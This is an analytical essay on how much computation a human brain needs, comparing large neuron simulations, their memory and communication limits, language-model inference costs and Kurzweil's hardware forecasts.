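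- 40 minutes = 2,400 seconds, so the machine was 2,400 times too slow
- 86 billion neurons ÷ 1.73 billion ≈ 50, so the network was 50 times too small
- 10^16 FLOP/s × 2,400 × 50 ≈ 10^21 FLOP/s

On this reckoning Kurzweil's figure is too low by a factor of a hundred thousand. (Medical Xpress gives the network's size as 1% of the brain's, not 2%. That is right if the brain has 10^15 synapses and one counts those instead of neurons, and it would double the result.)

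The calculation assumes that the machine spent its 40 minutes on arithmetic the network required. One way to check this is to repeat the calculation for other simulations. Lu and colleagues list two more on the K computer, one of the cortex and one of the cerebellum. Golosio and colleagues timed a model of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex on 32 V100 graphics processors.

| Simulation | Neurons | Machine speed, FLOP/s | Seconds per simulated second | Scaled to 86 billion neurons, FLOP/s |
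|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 4 × 10^17 | 32 | 10^23 |
| Macaque visual areas, 32 GPUs | 4 million | 5 × 10^14 | 15 | 2 × 10^20 |
| Random network, K computer | 1.73 billion | 10^16 | 2,400 | 10^21 |
| Cortex, K computer | 6 billion | 8 × 10^15 | 322 | 4 × 10^19 |
| Cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 10^16 | 416 | 5 × 10^18 |
| IBM, Sequoia | 530 billion | 2 × 10^16 | 1,542 | 5 × 10^18 |
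| Izhikevich, 27 processors | 100 billion | about 10^11 | 4.3 million | 3 × 10^17 |

The speed for the macaque model is a V100's speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is several times below the 10^14 FLOP/s it reaches at lower precision. The speed for Izhikevich's cluster assumes one operation per tick of a 3-gigahertz clock. His processors could sometimes do several, but even four per tick would raise his result only to about 10^18.

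The results range from 3 × 10^17 to 10^23. The mouse cortex simulation gives the highest result, partly because its neurons have hundreds of compartments. The other simulations all use simple neurons, but their results still differ by a factor of several thousand. Of the two cortical networks simulated on the K computer, the later one gives a result about 30 times lower. Its nearby neurons were more likely to connect than distant ones, so the programmers could keep most connected neurons close together in the machine. The lower result reflects a difference between the simulations, not a change in how much computation it would take to match a human brain.

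It is also odd that the slowest machine gives the lowest figure. Izhikevich simulated more synapses than any of the supercomputer teams, about seven times as many as IBM, but he had to pass spikes between only 27 processors. If the scaled figure measured the work that a brain-sized network needs, it would not depend on how many processors shared that work.

A better method is to count the operations a program actually performs. Feng and colleagues measured 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 1% of the 2.2 × 10^18 that the nodes could in theory reach. They also cite an estimate of 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, less than 2% of that machine's speed. The mouse simulation took 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, so it performed about 2.3 × 10^17 operations per simulated second, or 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. At the same number of operations per neuron, simulating 86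 billion neurons in real time would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is within the range that other detailed compartment models give.

Scaling by machine speed instead gave 10^23, which is above the upper limit of 7 × 10^21 set by the brain's energy use. The estimate of 10^21 from the K computer falls to about 10^19 if that machine also did useful arithmetic only 1% or 2% of the time, a share guessed from two other machines.

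The LineShine run performed about 7 × 10^19 operations, but how much brain activity it simulated is unknown. If it simulated ten seconds, it used 7 × 10^18 operations per second of brain activity; if it simulated a hundred, it used 7 × 10^17.

### Memory and communication

Most of the remaining 98% or 99% of a machine's capacity goes unused because the processors are waiting for data. When a spike arrives, the program looks up the sending neuron's synapses and changes the voltage of each receiving neuron. The receiving neurons' data is scattered across memory, and fetching it takes much longer than the one or two additions the program then performs.

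The synapses also have to fit in memory. Diesmann's team allowed 24 bytes for each synapse between excitatory neurons and used a total of about a petabyte of the K computer's memory. At 24 bytes each, a human brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take 2.4 to 24 petabytes. The LineShine nodes that Feng and colleagues used have about 10.6 petabytes of memory in total.

Feng and colleagues deal with the shortage much as Izhikevich did, by regenerating synapses instead of storing them. In their network, a random-number generator sets each synapse's target and strength. A generator started from the same seed always produces the same numbers, so the program can discard the synapses and recreate them whenever a neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the network, this and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of what it had been.

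The trick requires extra arithmetic unrelated to the brain, so even a count of operations performed can overstate what a simulation needs. It also works only for synapses that never change. Once learning changes a synapse, its strength depends on its whole history, which no seed can reproduce, so a simulated brain that learned would have to store its synapses.

Sending spikes between processors takes time too. The average message on LineShine was 357 bytes, but supercomputer links reach full speed only with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent one at a time, such messages would use about 4% of the available bandwidth. Each process also had to send messages to 19,000 others on average. Feng and colleagues therefore bundled messages that were going the same way. They also sent some early. A spike in a real brain takes time to travel down its axon, and the program can use that delay to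 get the message across the machine. These changes made the simulation 59% to 262% faster than standard communication methods did.

Lu and colleagues also concluded that memory and communication, rather than arithmetic, limited their simulation on GPUs. The brain's uneven wiring made the communication problem worse. The best-connected blocks in their model had up to 35 times as many outgoing connections as the least connected, so some processors had to handle far more messages than others. Golosio and colleagues also identify passing spikes between nodes as the main bottleneck when the simulated neurons are simple.

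Adding more processors helps only up to a point. If a share s of the work cannot be divided, N processors speed up a program by

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

which can never exceed 1/s. This is Amdahl's law. If only a millionth of the work is indivisible, a million processors make the program 500,000 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than a million times faster. In a brain simulation, processors regularly have to wait for each other's spikes before they can go on, and more processors do nothing to shorten that wait. *How Amdahl’s Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks* concludes that machines built from conventional processors cannot simulate the whole brain at all if the simulation is to include learning and development, least of all in real time.

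That is too strong as a general claim, since a model of a cat-sized cerebellum, with a billion neurons, has already run slightly faster than real time. But the LineShine results do show the limit. When Feng and colleagues moved a half-size brain model from 9,216 nodes to 18,432, efficiency fell from 93% to 71% because each node no longer had enough computation to cover the time spent on communication.

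### What the simulated brains can do

None of these networks can do what a brain does. Diesmann's team connected the neurons in their network at random because they wanted to test the software. The LineShine network has no plasticity and imitates a resting brain. Lu and colleagues came closest to testing function. They adjusted their model to match brain scans of a person doing a visual task, and its activity then correlated with the person's at more than 0.65. That is a fair result for a model of brain activity, but matching a scan is much easier than doing the task.

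These simulations can't show whether the machines are still too slow or the simulated neurons too simple, because nobody has the data to set the simulations up properly. Feng and colleagues know how strongly two blocks of brain connect on average, but not which neuron connects to which. A network with random synapses would recognise nothing, even on a machine a million times faster. Arkhipov made much the same point about the mouse cortex. His team had shown that a simulation of this size is technically feasible, which, he said, "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate." The model has no plasticity, none of the effects of neuromodulators, and only a crude version of the senses.

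The simulations are much better evidence about hardware. In 2013, Diesmann predicted that computers a hundred times faster than the K computer could simulate the whole brain down to single neurons and synapses, and he hoped such computers would exist within a decade. He was about right for simulations that use simple neurons and fixed synapses.

### What a language model costs to run

AI systems are evidence of the opposite kind, since they have useful abilities and almost no resemblance to a brain. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it multiplies numbers by its parameters, the weights it learned in training, and adds up the results. That is one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so

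FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

Only active parameters count because many large models consist of separate parts and use just a few of them for any one token. Mistral Large 4, a French model from October 2026, has 49 billion active parameters. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, it needs

2 × (49 × 10^9) × 50 ≈ 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s

The formula leaves out the computation that relates each new token to earlier text, which is small for a short conversation but can become large for a very long document. Fifty tokens a second is more than ten times as fast as people talk. At the speed of speech, the computation required would be below 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, but current models often write long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, so the higher speed is fairer.

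This is half the bottom of the usual range of 10^13 to 10^18, and a two-thousandth of Kurzweil's 10^16.

As in the brain simulations, fetching data from memory is a bottleneck here. If each weight takes one byte, writing 50 tokens a second for one user means fetching 2.5 × 10^12 bytes a second. The H100, a widely used AI chip, can fetch about 3.4 × 10^12 bytes and perform about 10^15 operations a second. A single user would therefore take up nearly three quarters of its capacity to fetch data but only half a per cent of its capacity for arithmetic. AI companies use more of the arithmetic capacity by serving many users at once, because they can use each weight they fetch for all of them. A brain simulation could share its synapses in this way only if it ran many copies of the same brain in step.

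The strongest models of 2026 outperform Mistral Large 4, but the companies that make them do not publish the models' sizes. If one of these models has ten times as many active parameters as Mistral Large 4, it needs 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. To reach 10^16 FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second, a model would need 100 trillion active parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of more than a thousand H100s. It seems unlikely that any company uses that much computation for a single stream of text. However, companies can run many copies of a model on one hard problem and keep the best answer. A thousand copies of a model that needs 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s use 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in total, and a fair comparison with one person would have to count them all.

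With this amount of computation, the strongest models write working software, answer specialists' questions in most sciences, and solve mathematical problems that would take an expert days. They are much worse than people at some other things. Their weights normally stay fixed after training, so after a month on a project, a model retains only what it recorded in its notes. On long tasks, models still make mistakes that a careful beginner would avoid. Robots are still clumsier than people at ordinary manual work.

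### The thousand-dollar brain

In 2005 Kurzweil also predicted that supercomputers would reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the 2010s and that the same speed would cost $1,000 by about 2020. He was right about the supercomputers, as the K computer showed.

The second forecast failed if a calculation means an ordinary 32-bit operation. Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card, introduced in September 2020 at $699, performs 3 × 10^13 such operations a second. That is about 4 × 10^13 per $1,000, a 250th of what Kurzweil had forecast. The RTX 5080, released in January 2025 at a list price of $999, performs 5.6 × 10^13, still only about a 180th of the forecast. Adjusting for inflation would narrow the gap slightly, since $1,000 in 2005 was worth about $1,600 twenty years later. Including the rest of the computer, and using shop prices where they exceeded the list price, would widen it.

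But Kurzweil's unit doesn't specify how precise a calculation has to be. With 4-bit numbers, which many AI programs can use, the RTX 5080 performs about 9 × 10^14 operations a second and misses his target only by a factor of eleven. In 2024 he also lowered his figure for the brain's likely maximum to 10^14, which the same card exceeds with 16-bit numbers. The forecast therefore either missed by a factor of more than a hundred or came true a few years late, depending on which of Kurzweil's figures for the brain one uses.

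Kurzweil had said that an estimate a thousand times too low would delay his forecasts by only about eight years. That was true only if computing kept getting cheaper at the rate he expected. Going by the list prices of these two cards, 32-bit computing per dollar improved by about 30% in a little over four years. At that rate, another factor of 180 would take more than 80 years. Two cards are too few to establish a trend, and chips for AI have improved much faster at low precision, but an error in the brain estimate now shifts a forecast by many more years than Kurzweil allowed for.

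Arithmetic isn't the only expense, because a simulation also needs memory. An RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, so storing 10^14 synapses at one byte each would take more than 6,000 cards, at a list price of over $6 million.

### Is the figure too high, or are abilities missing?

Models can do so much with 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s that a functional simulation of the brain may need far less than 10^16. Scaling up from a brain region gives a rough test of this. Suppose a person uses 10% of the brain for the work that language models do well. Dividing 5 × 10^12 by 0.1 gives 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and if the share is only 1%, the result is 5 × 10^14. The result would reach 10^16 only if the share were 0.05%, or about 43 million neurons, and people surely use far more of their brains than that to read, reason and write. A model ten times as large would raise the results for 10% and 1% to 5 × 10^14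 and 5 × 10^15, both still below Kurzweil's figure.

But the brain may do reading and programming inefficiently, like mental arithmetic. Abilities that evolved earlier, such as seeing and moving, could require much more computation per neuron.

Sight is a good example because we can estimate the computation it requires. Many AI models turn pictures into tokens. If Mistral Large 4 processed ten pictures a second at an assumed 1,000 tokens each, it would handle 10,000 tokens a second and need about 10^15 FLOP/s. That is 200 times what it needs for text and equal to Carlsmith's best guess for the whole brain. An image classifier can name the objects in ten pictures a second with only 10^10 FLOP/s. Human-like sight probably requires something between the two, since a classifier can't predict what is about to fall off a table, and running every patch of every picture through a large language model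 is wasteful.

The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate. With the usual training method, learning from a token takes two to three times as much arithmetic as producing one, so a model that trained itself continuously would need perhaps 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Engineers could easily supply that much computation, but they don't train models this way, mainly because a model that trains on a narrow stream of new experience tends to lose some of what it knew before, and because it learns much less from a single example than a person does. If a better learning rule could solve these problems with about as much arithmetic, the estimate would barely change. If the solution requires something like the many internal variables in Benna and Fusi's model of synapses, or long rehearsal of old memories, the estimate could rise by another factor of ten or more.

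So adding the missing abilities could plausibly raise the computation required by a system like Mistral Large 4 to 10^15 FLOP/s, or to 10^16 with some pessimism about learning. A figure of 10^21 is much harder to justify, because the missing abilities would then have to take two hundred million times as much computation as everything the model can already do.
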